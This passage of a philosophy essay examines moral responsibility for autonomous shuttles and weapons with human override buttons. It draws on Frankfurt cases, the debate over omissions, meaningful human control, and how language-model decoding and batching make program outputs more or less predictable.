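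A defender of Frankfurt might suggest that Black could just nudge Jones's brain at the moment of decision and leave Jones to carry out the killing himself. Di Nucci replies that Jones, once back in control, would presumably return to his earlier inclination, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over. This reply seems hasty, because in Frankfurt's story Black makes Jones *decide* to kill Smith, and a man who has made that decision may well carry it out unassisted.

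Another reply is that Di Nucci may be right about who would have acted and still not have saved PAP. Clarke (2011) notes in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* that Fischer calls the slight alternatives that remain in such stories "flickers of freedom" and argues that they are not robust enough to ground responsibility. If Jones's only alternative was to have Black overpower him, it is difficult to see how that alternative could make him responsible when he kills Smith on his own.

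His point does change how we should describe a takeover. In the earlier case, the operator mistook the pedestrian for a shadow and would have overruled any braking. If she had done so, she, not the program, would have driven into the pedestrian. So although the collision was inevitable, the program need not have been the one driving.

In a footnote, Di Nucci says that on the guidance view Black takes part even when he stays idle, because he keeps the power to correct or block what Jones does. That seems wrong for Black, who would become a participant in a killing he only watched, but more plausible for an operator whose job is to watch. Perhaps the power to intervene makes someone a participant only if she also has a duty to use it, but Frankfurt does not mention duties in his account of the coasting driver.

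### Tracking and tracing

If the shuttle's program cannot answer for hitting a pedestrian, people will want to know who can. A situation in which nobody can is known as a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives the example of an autonomous drone whose commander has ordered it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The drone is what Himmelreich calls a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs and act but cannot be morally responsible. The commander never chose to bomb those soldiers. On Himmelreich's definition, there is a gap if a merely minimal agent does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. (He admits that this seems to cover animals too, which makes him doubt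 that gaps are a problem in themselves.)

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent such gaps by specifying what meaningful human control requires. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt the two conditions for guidance control to this larger mechanism. Having a human present is not enough to satisfy these conditions, because she may have too little information, or her only task may be to push a button by reflex when a light comes on.

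Their *tracking* condition replaces reasons-responsiveness. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false. Similarly, a system under meaningful human control must track the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A shuttle that braked for reflective jackets and not for people would have the same defect, even if its record were good.

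Their *tracing* condition replaces ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly blame her for what it does. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overrate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

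Neither condition mentions an override. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a person can be in control from far away and long beforehand. So a shuttle might be under meaningful human control even when nobody is in the control room, and having an operator at the stop button might not be enough for such control.

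If an operator leaves a working stop button unpressed and the shuttle runs someone over, the arrangement may still be under meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires only reasonable reliability, so one failure at one crossing does not show that the shuttle and its operator fail to track the reasons for protecting pedestrians. The tracing condition is also satisfied if the operator understands the shuttle and knows that others will hold her to account. This result is possible because the conditions describe a standing arrangement, not whether someone used it well.

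The dead button changes the result for tracing because the operator is wrong about what her equipment can do. The result then depends on whether she was in a position to know better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system. Before he starts work, he is supposed to check that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him. If he skips the check and later cannot prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If the fault lay with engineers or inspectors on whom he reasonably relied, the responsibility may trace back to them. In the operator's case, we would need to know whether it was her job to test the button that morning.

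### Control over a risk

Himmelreich starts from regulative control instead. He says that a person has *robust tracking control* over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order that she can give;
2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur, and this holds in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur, and this too holds in all relevantly similar situations.

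He offers this only as a sufficient condition. "Order" is a loose term, so pressing a button can count. The control is robust because the condition must hold in "all relevantly similar situations", so it isn't enough that the commander gave the order and the outcome happened to follow. He sets aside the question of which situations are relevantly similar.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a demanding standard for the machine, which has to respond to moral reasons, while Himmelreich sets one for the commander, whose order has to settle the outcome across a range of situations. He deliberately chooses the harder standard for the commander because, if commanders can have even this much control over something that matters, lack of control cannot be what creates a responsibility gap.

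He tests the definition on two cases. In Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, the bombing follows the order, so the commander controls the bombing. In Command 2, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and she has no contact with it during the mission. The weapon finds a target that it can attack only immediately, correctly judges it legitimate, and attacks. The commander did not control whether *this* target was bombed, since in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to a different target or to none.

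Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes. The *particular outcome* is that the weapon bombs this target. The *probabilistic outcome* is that, once sent out, it bombs some target or none. The commander controls only the probabilistic outcome, because without the order there would have been no risk of the weapon bombing anything.

This may seem to let her off too lightly. Himmelreich presents the worry as a trilemma, three claims that cannot all be true:

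1. The commander does not have control over the particular outcome.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular outcome.

Someone who accepts Fischer and Ravizza's weaker notion of control can deny the first claim. Philosophers reject the second for different reasons. Some think we can be responsible for outcomes that result from luck. Others think responsibility depends on what an outcome reflects about our judgments, and others think it is enough that the outcome traces back to something we did control.

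Himmelreich denies the third claim. In his case Random Killing, a killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random, and it kills victim 1. The killer controlled whether one of them would die but not which one, and nobody thinks that this lack of control excuses him. Himmelreich concludes that the killer's responsibility rests partly on his control over the probabilistic outcome. When we hold him responsible for victim 1's death, we are right that he deserves blame, but we may be wrong about exactly what he controlled. Similarly, the commander is responsible for taking a risk.

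Random Killing supports this conclusion better than Command 2 does, because the killer's machine was certain to kill someone. The commander's probabilistic outcome includes the possibility that the weapon bombs nothing. Once we add that the weapon has been sent out, this outcome amounts to little more than her having sent it, which is easy to control. Himmelreich acknowledges part of the difficulty when he leaves open how improbable a particular outcome can be and still belong to the probabilistic one.

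Surprisingly, his definition also implies that the operator of the braking shuttle does not control the stop, although she guarantees it. The program brakes, so the shuttle would stop whether or not she pressed the button, and the third condition fails. Himmelreich avoids such cases by assuming that people at different levels of a military hierarchy control separate domains. An override cannot satisfy that assumption, since its purpose is to give two parties power over the same thing.

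In the unpressed button case, the operator could have prevented the collision by pressing the button, and she allowed it by not pressing. She therefore had robust tracking control over the collision, provided that the program fails to brake in every relevantly similar situation. If it brakes late but just in time in some of them, she controlled only whether the pedestrian was at risk. Control over that risk still seems enough to make her answerable.

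The operator with the dead button could not have given any order that would have affected the collision or the risk. But whoever sent the shuttle out that morning did control the risk, because keeping it in the depot would have removed it. Himmelreich's account would probably lead us to question that person first.

### A button and no time to use it

In the cases so far, the operator sees the pedestrian in time. A real operator often would not, or would see only a shape. Seumas Miller (2025) sorts weapons that attack unless a human overrides them by what their operators can realistically do.

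With the first type, the operator has enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgment about each attack. With the second, there are too many attackers for her to do that, as when many enemy aircraft arrive at once. She can still call off the whole engagement at the start or later, and Miller thinks she is responsible if she fails to do so when she should. With the third, there is a single attacker with civilians close by, and the operator has no time to make the careful judgment the situation requires. She can physically press the button, but she can't make an informed decision about whether to press it.

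A shuttle operator may move between the first and third types within one trip. If a pedestrian is crossing slowly in daylight, the operator has a real choice. If he steps out from behind a van, her button still works, but she has perhaps half a second to press it. Robust tracking control is the same in both cases, since the shuttle would stop if she pressed. For the third type of weapon, Miller focuses instead on the commanders who jointly decide to deploy it, and he regards that decision as a moral dilemma whose answer may depend on the military setting.

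He also describes an override as a kind of "meta control". The human can shut the machine down or take over from it, even though she would perform its task much worse. He adds that shutting a weapon down leaves its users no worse off than if they had never switched it on. This holds less well for vehicles. A shuttle that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that never left the depot, so an operator who hesitates to press stop may have a good reason.

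Wood (2026) goes further and argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that they cannot override. They control it beforehand, by limiting its range and payload, by choosing the place and time of the attack, and by deciding which sensor readings count as a target. For example, a commander whose anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a tractor can send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. Wood calls such a weapon a *will-extending system*, because it carries out what a competent user has decided, within limits she has set.

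Wood contrasts this with a *will-offloading system*, to which people surrender their judgment. His main example is software that recommends targets to human officers. The officers make every final choice, but if they defer to the software, he thinks they no longer meaningfully control anything.

The distinction is a reason to doubt the common assumption that adding an override adds control. An operator who has learned that the shuttle is nearly always right, and who presses the button only when an alarm sounds, has offloaded her judgment even though the button works. The planners who limited the shuttle to a quiet route and the speed of a bicycle may have more control than she does over whether it hurts anyone. However, Wood assumes that users act in good faith and understand the system, and he excludes machines that keep learning after deployment.

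Wood also objects to the tracking condition. Suppose he sets his smart thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat detects that Wood is wearing a thick sweater and cools the room. It does not track his moral reason to keep the room warm, yet he still controls it, and he is at fault for forgetting his colleague. By the same reasoning, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it with gross negligence.

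This shows that *control* of a device does not require the device to track moral reasons, but it is less clear whether it refutes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They want to know which arrangements prevent unwanted outcomes as well as who is to blame afterwards, and a thermostat that endangers visitors is a poor arrangement even if we know whom to blame. The disagreement may be partly about how much "meaningful" should cover.

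### Sharks and wet matches

A different problem arises when the operator does not press the stop button, but the button would not have worked anyway. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for an act he could not have avoided, so perhaps the operator is likewise responsible for failing to prevent a collision she could not have prevented. Philosophers have debated this question since the 1980s, mostly using examples in which someone fails to rescue a drowning child.

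In Fischer and Ravizza's case Sharks, John leaves a child to drown, not knowing that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not, it seems, for failing to save the child. In a contrasting case, Matthew rescues a child. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him carry out the rescue anyway. Matthew deserves praise, even though he could not have done otherwise either.

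Such pairs suggest that a person can be responsible for doing something she could not have avoided, but not for failing to do something she could not have done. Fischer defended a difference of this kind in *Responsibility and Failure*. If this difference exists, the operator with the dead button is not responsible for failing to stop the shuttle, because she could not have stopped it.

Frankfurt replied in 1994 that the comparison is unfair because the sharks are out in the water, while Matthew's guilt would have affected his own deliberation. Suppose there are no sharks, but if John had begun to think of saving the child, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven out the thought. John never begins to think of it. He still could not have saved the child, yet he seems just as responsible for the failure as Matthew is for the rescue. Frankfurt argued that the impossibility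 of saving the child therefore cannot be what excuses John in Sharks.

The philosopher Alison McIntyre describes two cases, discussed by Fischer, that are even closer to the control room. A forest ranger believes he could stop an advancing fire by burning the timber in its path, using petrol from his truck and the matches in his kitchen, but he decides not to. In the first version, which resembles the case of the dead button, he would have failed because the fuel tank has leaked dry and the matches are lying in a puddle. In the second, the petrol and matches are fine, but environmentalists opposed to fire prevention have hired a neurologist who would have stopped him from deciding to use them. McIntyre holds that the ranger is not responsible for the spread of the fire in the first version but may be in the second.

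Fischer came to accept that the ability to do otherwise does not mark the difference, and proposed that guidance control does, for omissions as well as actions. A failure such as not saving a child involves both a bodily omission and a result in the world, so he applies the two-stage test he uses for consequences. Sharks fails the second stage because swimming out would not have saved the child, so the result is not sensitive to John's staying put. In the neurologist case, the test leaves out the neurologist's interference, so the result is sensitive to the bodily omission.

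On this account the operator has guidance control of not pressing the button, whether or not it works. She also has guidance control of the failure to stop the shuttle, but only if the button works, because otherwise the shuttle would have hit the pedestrian even if she had pressed it.

### Broken wires and saboteurs

This gives a sensible answer for a wire that broke last night. But suppose the wire is intact and a saboteur is watching the operator. If she reached for the button, he would cut the wire before the signal got through. She does not reach for it, so he does nothing.

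Fischer and Ravizza consider a similar case, Penned-In Sharks, in which a villain keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them if anyone attempted a rescue. They hold that John is responsible for not saving the child in this case. Opening the pen is a "triggering event" that did not occur, like the driving instructor's grabbing the second wheel, so their test excludes it. By this test, the operator would be responsible for the collision if a saboteur was about to cut the wire, but not if the wire was already broken.

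Clarke finds this unbelievable, and it is hard to disagree with him. He imagines that the pen has no guard, but that a shark excited by John's splashing would have broken the gate. He says it should make no difference whether a man or a shark opens it. The same problem arises if pressing the button would have blown a faulty fuse. We could call that a triggering event or merely what happens when someone presses a button with a faulty fuse, and the operator's responsibility for a man's death should not depend on which description we choose.

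Clarke suggests another condition, that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. The operator with the broken wire does not meet this condition, because she would not have been able to stop the shuttle even if she had intended to. The same is true with the saboteur and the faulty fuse. But suppose instead that a neurologist would have prevented her from forming the intention, and would have done nothing else. If she had somehow formed it, she would have been able to stop the shuttle, so she meets the condition and may be responsible for the collision.

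The condition also allows an operator to be responsible when the stop button is dead. Suppose that the wire is broken, but an engineer would have reconnected it in time on seeing the operator reach for the button. The operator would then have succeeded, so she can be responsible for the collision. Clarke uses a case with this structure, in which a marine biologist would have lured the sharks away, as a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza. Their test seems to leave out the biologist's help as well as the villain's interference.

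Clarke's condition fits these cases, but he presents it as a first step towards a theory, and it does not explain why an obstacle to intending should matter less than an obstacle to succeeding. Swenson uses this gap in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*. He argues that if John is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible when the sharks are in a pen, and so he is not responsible when the obstacle is an intervener in his own deliberation. Each step seems small, but the last case is the one Frankfurt used against the asymmetry.

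Swenson then argues that these omissions do not differ in any morally relevant way from the actions in ordinary Frankfurt cases, as Cova (2017) explains in a reply, *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility*. If John is excused, so is Jones, and Frankfurt's counterexample to PAP fails.

Fischer and Ravizza would reject the step that introduces the pen, and Clarke would reject the one that introduces the intervener. Clarke's seems the better place to stop, because someone who would have failed however hard she tried is recognisably different from someone who would have succeeded if only she had wanted to. The extension to Jones is also open to Cova and Naar's point that omissions depend on ability in a way that a vote does not. Even so, anyone who thinks Jones is obviously responsible should probably feel less sure after going through the sequence.

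Carolina Sartorio argues that a moral asymmetry between actions and omissions has a causal basis. Clarke also reports her view that such a result is caused by the person's not doing something, rather than by whatever the person was doing instead. This fits the control room, where the operator's sipping tea caused nothing that matters. If she contributed to the collision, she did so by not pressing. It is natural to call her not pressing one of the causes if the button worked, but this is doubtful if the button was dead, because pressing would have changed nothing. That doubt would explain why the collision does not seem to be her responsibility in that case. Formal causal models can make the comparison more exact. Clarke would prefer a theory of responsibility that does not depend on whether omissions can be causes, since philosophers disagree about that too.

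The dead button may not be a Frankfurt case at all. Byrd (2007) argues in *Moral responsibility and omissions* that the counterfactual intervener must be a rational agent. On this view, a saboteur could play Black's part, but a broken wire could not. Frankfurt would have disagreed, since he allowed a machine or a natural force to replace Black.

### Not trying, not pressing and the collision

Much of the puzzle about the dead button comes from asking whether the operator is responsible without saying what for. She did not try to stop the shuttle, she did not press the button, and she did not prevent the collision. Which of these three things she could have done depends on what is wrong with the equipment.

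The operator is responsible for not trying to stop the machine, assuming she saw the pedestrian, had time to react and had no good reason to hold back. The broken wire did not prevent her from trying, and she did not know about it, so it cannot have been her reason for doing nothing. Frankfurt gives almost the same explanation of why Black does not excuse Jones.

She is also responsible for not pressing, because a person can press a disconnected button. But suppose a clear plastic cover had jammed shut over the button without her noticing. Clarke has a similar case in which he decides not to scratch his head, unaware that steel bars would have stopped his arm. He thinks he would not be responsible for not scratching, though he might be for not trying to. The operator with the jammed cover would likewise be responsible only for not trying.

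If the stop button is dead, the operator is not responsible for failing to prevent the collision. Fischer, McIntyre and Clarke all give this verdict about similar cases, although they disagree about the reason. If the button works, she can be responsible for that failure. When Himmelreich's trilemma is applied to the dead button, the natural response is again to deny the third claim. She had no control over the collision and is not responsible for it, but she may still be responsible for something else.

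In all of these cases, it matters why the operator did not press stop. So far she has decided not to, but operators also get distracted. In one of Clarke's earlier examples, a babysitter named Sam forgets his promise to look after a child. A scientist would have intervened if Sam had been about to remember, but never had to. Clarke thinks Sam is responsible for not turning up, because his absence depended on his forgetting and he was responsible for forgetting. An operator who missed the pedestrian because she was reading her messages is in a similar position if her button worked. If someone had given her twelve screens to watch, it would be much harder to say that the lapse was her fault.

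If two operators behave identically but only one has a working button, only that one is responsible for the collision. Many people will feel that both deserve the same blame, since both saw a man in danger and let the shuttle go on. This is compatible with the verdicts above if we accept a distinction from Michael Zimmerman. His *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) separates how responsible a person is from what she is responsible for. The operator with the dead button may be just as much at fault as the other, even though she is responsible for fewer things, the collision not being one of them.

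If neither the program nor the second operator is responsible for the collision, there may be a responsibility gap, unless someone else should have found the broken wire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for the person whose job it was to test the button, and Himmelreich for the person who sent the shuttle out. If the wire broke a minute before the shuttle reached the crossing, after everyone had done their checks, there may be nobody to blame for the collision, although the operator is still to blame for doing nothing.

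## Predicting the act: deterministic and randomly sampled programs

An operator who waits to see whether the shuttle brakes may press stop too late. Black avoids this problem by using a prior sign, an early indication of what Jones will decide, to judge whether to step in. Without one, he would have to either wait, as the operator does, or interfere every time and no longer be idle.

Frankfurt said only that Black is "an excellent judge of such things". Hunt and Shabo (2013), in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, reply that even an excellent judge needs evidence. If Jones is going to decide as Black wants, something detectable must already distinguish that situation from one in which Black has to intervene. For example, if Jones always blushes shortly before he decides to steal something, Black can watch for the blush and intervene only if it doesn't appear.

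Defenders of PAP have used the sign against Frankfurt in two ways. Some argue that the sign gives Jones an alternative after all. Others argue that Frankfurt's argument fails however reliably the sign predicts the decision.

### Flickers of freedom

The simplest version of the first objection is that Jones blushed, but perhaps he could have failed to blush. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a better version, from Margery Naylor. Jones voted *on his own*, and he could have avoided doing that. If he had leaned the other way, Black would have caused the vote, and Jones would not have voted on his own.

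Fischer does not consider these flickers of freedom *robust* enough to ground responsibility. For him, a robust alternative must at least involve voluntary behaviour. A blush is not voluntary, and in Naylor's alternative Jones doesn't seem to do anything, because Black causes what happens. (Himmelreich's "robust tracking control" is unrelated to this sense of "robust".)

An example in Moya (2016), *Frankfurtian Reflections*, shows why size is not the issue. John tells Jane a malicious lie. He could easily have sucked a sweet he had in his pocket, which, unknown to him, would have made him so ill that he forgot about lying. He would then have been blameless. We blame him partly because he could have kept quiet, but not because he could have sucked the sweet, since he had no idea what it would do.

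Moya quotes a definition of robustness by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, under which keeping quiet is a robust alternative but sucking the sweet is not. An alternative to a wrongful act is robust if the agent could have taken it voluntarily and would have been blameless as a result. She must also have been sensitive to both facts, at least enough to grasp that she would probably be blameless.

Some defenders of PAP reject the demand for robustness. They say a flicker matters because it shows that nothing determined Jones to act as he did. This may be right, but then the alternative is only evidence. Jones is responsible because nothing determined his act, whereas PAP was supposed to be a claim about alternatives.

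### The dilemma

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each developed a more damaging objection, called the dilemma defence. It starts from the question of whether the sign, or whatever underlies it, settles what Jones will decide.

If the sign settles what Jones will decide, his decision has a deterministic cause, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible for it. Frankfurt most needs to persuade the incompatibilist, but the story has assumed the determinism that she thinks rules out responsibility. If the sign doesn't settle what Jones will decide, he may blush, Black may leave him alone, and Jones may still decide not to steal. That alternative is a complete decision of his own, not a mere flicker of freedom. So either Jones's responsibility is in doubt or he could have done otherwise, and a counterexample to PAP needs a responsible agent who could not have done otherwise.

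Fischer accepts determinism and tries to show that his case works anyway. In his version, Jones raises his left eyebrow before choosing the Democrat and his right eyebrow before choosing the Republican. Black sees the left eyebrow go up, knows what must follow, and does nothing. Fischer concludes only that if Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives isn't the reason. He then argues separately that determinism does not undermine responsibility in any other way.

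This avoids begging the question, but the first step is questionable. Black can safely do nothing only because determinism guarantees the vote, so it is hard to judge what Black contributes to the story while setting determinism aside.

Eleonore Stump tried to find a third option. If a decision takes time, its opening stage could alert Black. No earlier sign would settle what Jones decides, and Black would stop any decision he didn't want as soon as it began. As Hunt and Shabo report, Widerker answered that Jones could still *begin* to decide otherwise, which may be all that PAP requires. He also denied that decisions have stages. In his view, someone can be in the process of trying to decide whether to kill Smith, but not in the process of deciding *to* kill him.

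### Doing without the sign

In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb devised a Frankfurt case that needs no sign. Ginet and Palmer (2010), in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, describe its structure. A man makes a decision through his own indeterministic process, while a second process running in him would have caused the same decision at the same moment if he had not made it on his own. In the original story, Bob decides to steal Ann's car, and Black started the backup process an hour earlier. Black doesn't need to detect anything, because the backup runs regardless.

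Critics object that the backup is still active when Bob decides. An active deterministic process normally has its effect, so they ask why this one doesn't. If it does, it helped to cause Bob's decision, and the case again involves deterministic causation. Mele and Robb reply that Bob is constituted so that his own process causes the decision whenever the two coincide. They add that the backup disables the neural pathways Bob would have needed for any other decision, so the two processes can never produce conflicting decisions.

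David Hunt built a case from this second idea alone. Jones deliberates indeterministically and reaches his decision by himself, but something has blocked every neural pathway to any other decision. He never tries those pathways, just as Locke's contented man never tries the door.

Critics usually object that if the structures in Jones's brain allow only one decision, they seem to determine it. Pereboom compares Jones to an atom that can swerve at random but is falling through a frictionless tube that fits it exactly, so it can't go anywhere else. He finds it unclear whether the atom's path is then determined, and a case that depends on this question is unlikely to persuade many incompatibilists.

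Blockage also threatens guidance control. Suppose Jones had learned that the car had a device that kills thieves. With the other pathways blocked, he would have decided to steal it anyway, so his mechanism no longer seems to respond to reasons. Fischer can exclude Black's interference from his test, but it is harder to exclude a block that is in Jones's brain throughout his deliberation.

### Joe's tax return

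Hunt and Pereboom independently designed a better case by adding a *buffer*, a step the agent would have to take before he could decide otherwise. Taking that step would trigger the intervener. In Hunt's case Revenge, Smith has insulted Jones, and the idea of killing Smith grows on Jones until he decides to do it. Jones could have decided against it only by first considering not killing Smith, and Black would have intervened as soon as he considered it.

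In Pereboom's tax evasion case, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal deduction for a fee he paid when he bought his house. He probably won't be caught, and if he is, he can plead ignorance. Only moral reasons could stop him, and only if he first gave them a certain level of attention, which he could do at will. Even then, he could still choose either way. But a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him choose to cheat if it detected that level of attention. Joe doesn't give moral reasons that much attention, and he cheats on his own.

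Here the device waits for a sign that never appears. Joe could have started to attend at any moment while deliberating, so the sign's earlier absence did not settle what he would do, and the case does not bring back determinism. Even so, he could not have decided to pay the tax. He could only have become more attentive, and Pereboom denies that this is a robust alternative to deciding to cheat. Joe had no reason to think that attention alone would make him blameless, just as John had no reason to think so about the sweet.

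Robert Lockie objects, much as Di Nucci does about Black, that a choice forced by the device would not be Joe's. If so, Joe could have avoided choosing to cheat by paying attention. Moya finds this description plausible but thinks it doesn't help PAP, because Joe could not have known that paying attention would let him escape blame.

Christopher Franklin and David Palmer object that the device would need a moment to work, so Joe could at least have avoided deciding exactly when he did. Hunt and Shabo reply that we do not ordinarily hold people responsible for deciding at an exact time. And if Joe is responsible for deciding to cheat, he is responsible for something he could not avoid, even if he could have avoided deciding at that moment.

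A defender of PAP could also reply that Joe's blame for cheating derives from his blame for being inattentive. Most versions of the principle allow responsibility to trace back to an earlier, avoidable act. For example, a man who can't control his temper when drunk is to blame for a punch because he chose to drink. Pereboom concedes that Joe is to blame for his inattention and had a robust alternative to it. He thinks Joe is also to blame for the decision to cheat itself, which seems right, but the possibility of derivative blame makes the case less decisive than it first appears.

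Buffer cases are probably the best answer to the dilemma, and Fischer also hopes they will work. But he concedes to his critics that nobody has yet described an agent who has no alternatives at all and still seems responsible.

### How a language model picks a token

These cases rely on stipulations about brains that nobody can check, but an engineer can find out whether anything determines a program's output in advance. Suppose the shuttle's program is a language model that writes its driving commands.

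Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how such a model produces text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or another small unit of text. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

Here z(i) is the score of token i, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how widely probability is spread across the tokens. A procedure called a decoder then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next step.

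Suppose only two tokens matter at the crossing, *brake* with a score of 2 and *go* with a score of 1. Exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so at a temperature of 1 the probability of braking is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between the scores before softmax, and a temperature of 2 halves it.

| Temperature | Probability of *brake* | Probability of *go* |
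|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

*Brake* stays ahead at every temperature, but the formula never gives *go* a probability of exactly zero.

The simplest decoding method, greedy decoding, always takes the token with the highest score and involves no randomness. Setting the temperature to zero would mean dividing the scores by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. With these scores, a shuttle that uses greedy decoding will brake.

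A sampling decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks *brake* if the number is below 0.73 and *go* otherwise, so a draw of 0.41 stops the shuttle. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator's starting number, called the seed, determines every draw.

Sampling with a known seed is therefore repeatable, as Hydari and Iqbal prove by induction. If two copies of a model have the same weights, text, decoder and generator state, and their arithmetic agrees exactly, they compute the same probabilities and make the same random draw, so they produce the same token. Their text and generator states then match at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

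A computer can instead take its draws from a physical source, such as electrical noise or a quantum event, so there is no seed to look up. Whether these sources are truly undetermined is a question for physics, and quantum sources are the best candidates. Below, "true randomness" means that nothing beforehand determines the draw.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Two runs of a greedy program often differ in practice, although in theory anyone can predict the second from the first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports an experiment that gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged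 at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result slightly. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that, in language models, this order varies because graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Its reason is that running the same matrix multiplication repeatedly on the same processor gives identical results.

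A server handles many users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the same question can get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. When the lab replaced the relevant routines with ones whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

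That fix slows the model down. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the better of its two deterministic versions, a slowdown of 61.5 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for another system. That system also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampled answers repeatable too.

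Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They had a small model make 32,640 next-token choices with each text running alone, repeated the run, and then ran the same texts in batches of 32. No choices changed in the repeat run, but batching changed 62, or 0.19 per cent. In all 62, the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3 per cent of all the choices. The shuttle's scores of 2 and 1 are much further apart, and none of the 7,370 choices with a gap between 1 and 2 changed.

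Even a low rate of changed tokens matters, because the model computes each later token from the text that precedes it. Earlier studies of larger models found that batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of token choices. At 0.3 per cent, a text of about 230 tokens would have an even chance of containing at least one change, if the changes were independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 per cent of the texts generated for mathematics problems differed somewhere between running alone and running in a batch. Training the model to separate its two leading scores more widely reduced this to 38.1 per cent, but made its answers somewhat less accurate.

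The differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the effect of batch size vanished at some text lengths, apparently by accident. One model gave the same scores at every batch size they tried with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 256 tokens, more than half of the gaps between its leading scores changed. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the program was perfectly predictable. The effect also disappeared when the researchers made the model calculate with more digits, which takes roughly twice the memory and computing power.

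Above temperature zero, rounding changes the probabilities from which the program samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, across several processors and batch sizes, probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. This pattern follows from the softmax formula. If rounding widens the gap between *brake* and *go* from 1 to 1.05, the probability of braking at a temperature of 1 rises from 0.731 to 0.741. Even with the seed fixed, about one draw in a hundred would then fall between the old threshold and the new one, and the shuttle would brake instead of going. If the gap had been 5, the same increase of 0.05 would raise the probability by only about 0.0003.

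### Running a copy ahead of the shuttle

Kane, Widerker and Ginet were writing about people, so applying their dilemma to programs is an inference. The inference is fairly direct, because the dilemma depends only on whether something available beforehand settles the act.

An intervener can predict what a greedy program will do by giving a copy of it the same camera images and internal state and running the copy on a faster computer, so that the copy finishes first. The operator at the stop button was at best a Bodyguard, who steps in once the unwanted act has begun, but someone with a fast copy can be a Preemptor. She does nothing if the copy brakes, and otherwise has time to change what the original is about to do.

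However, the copy can predict only the program's response to what has already reached the shuttle's sensors. What the shuttle does two seconds from now depends on where the pedestrian goes in the meantime, and the copy has no images of that. The prediction gives little warning if the program reacts in a few milliseconds, but much more if the program is a language model that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before each command.

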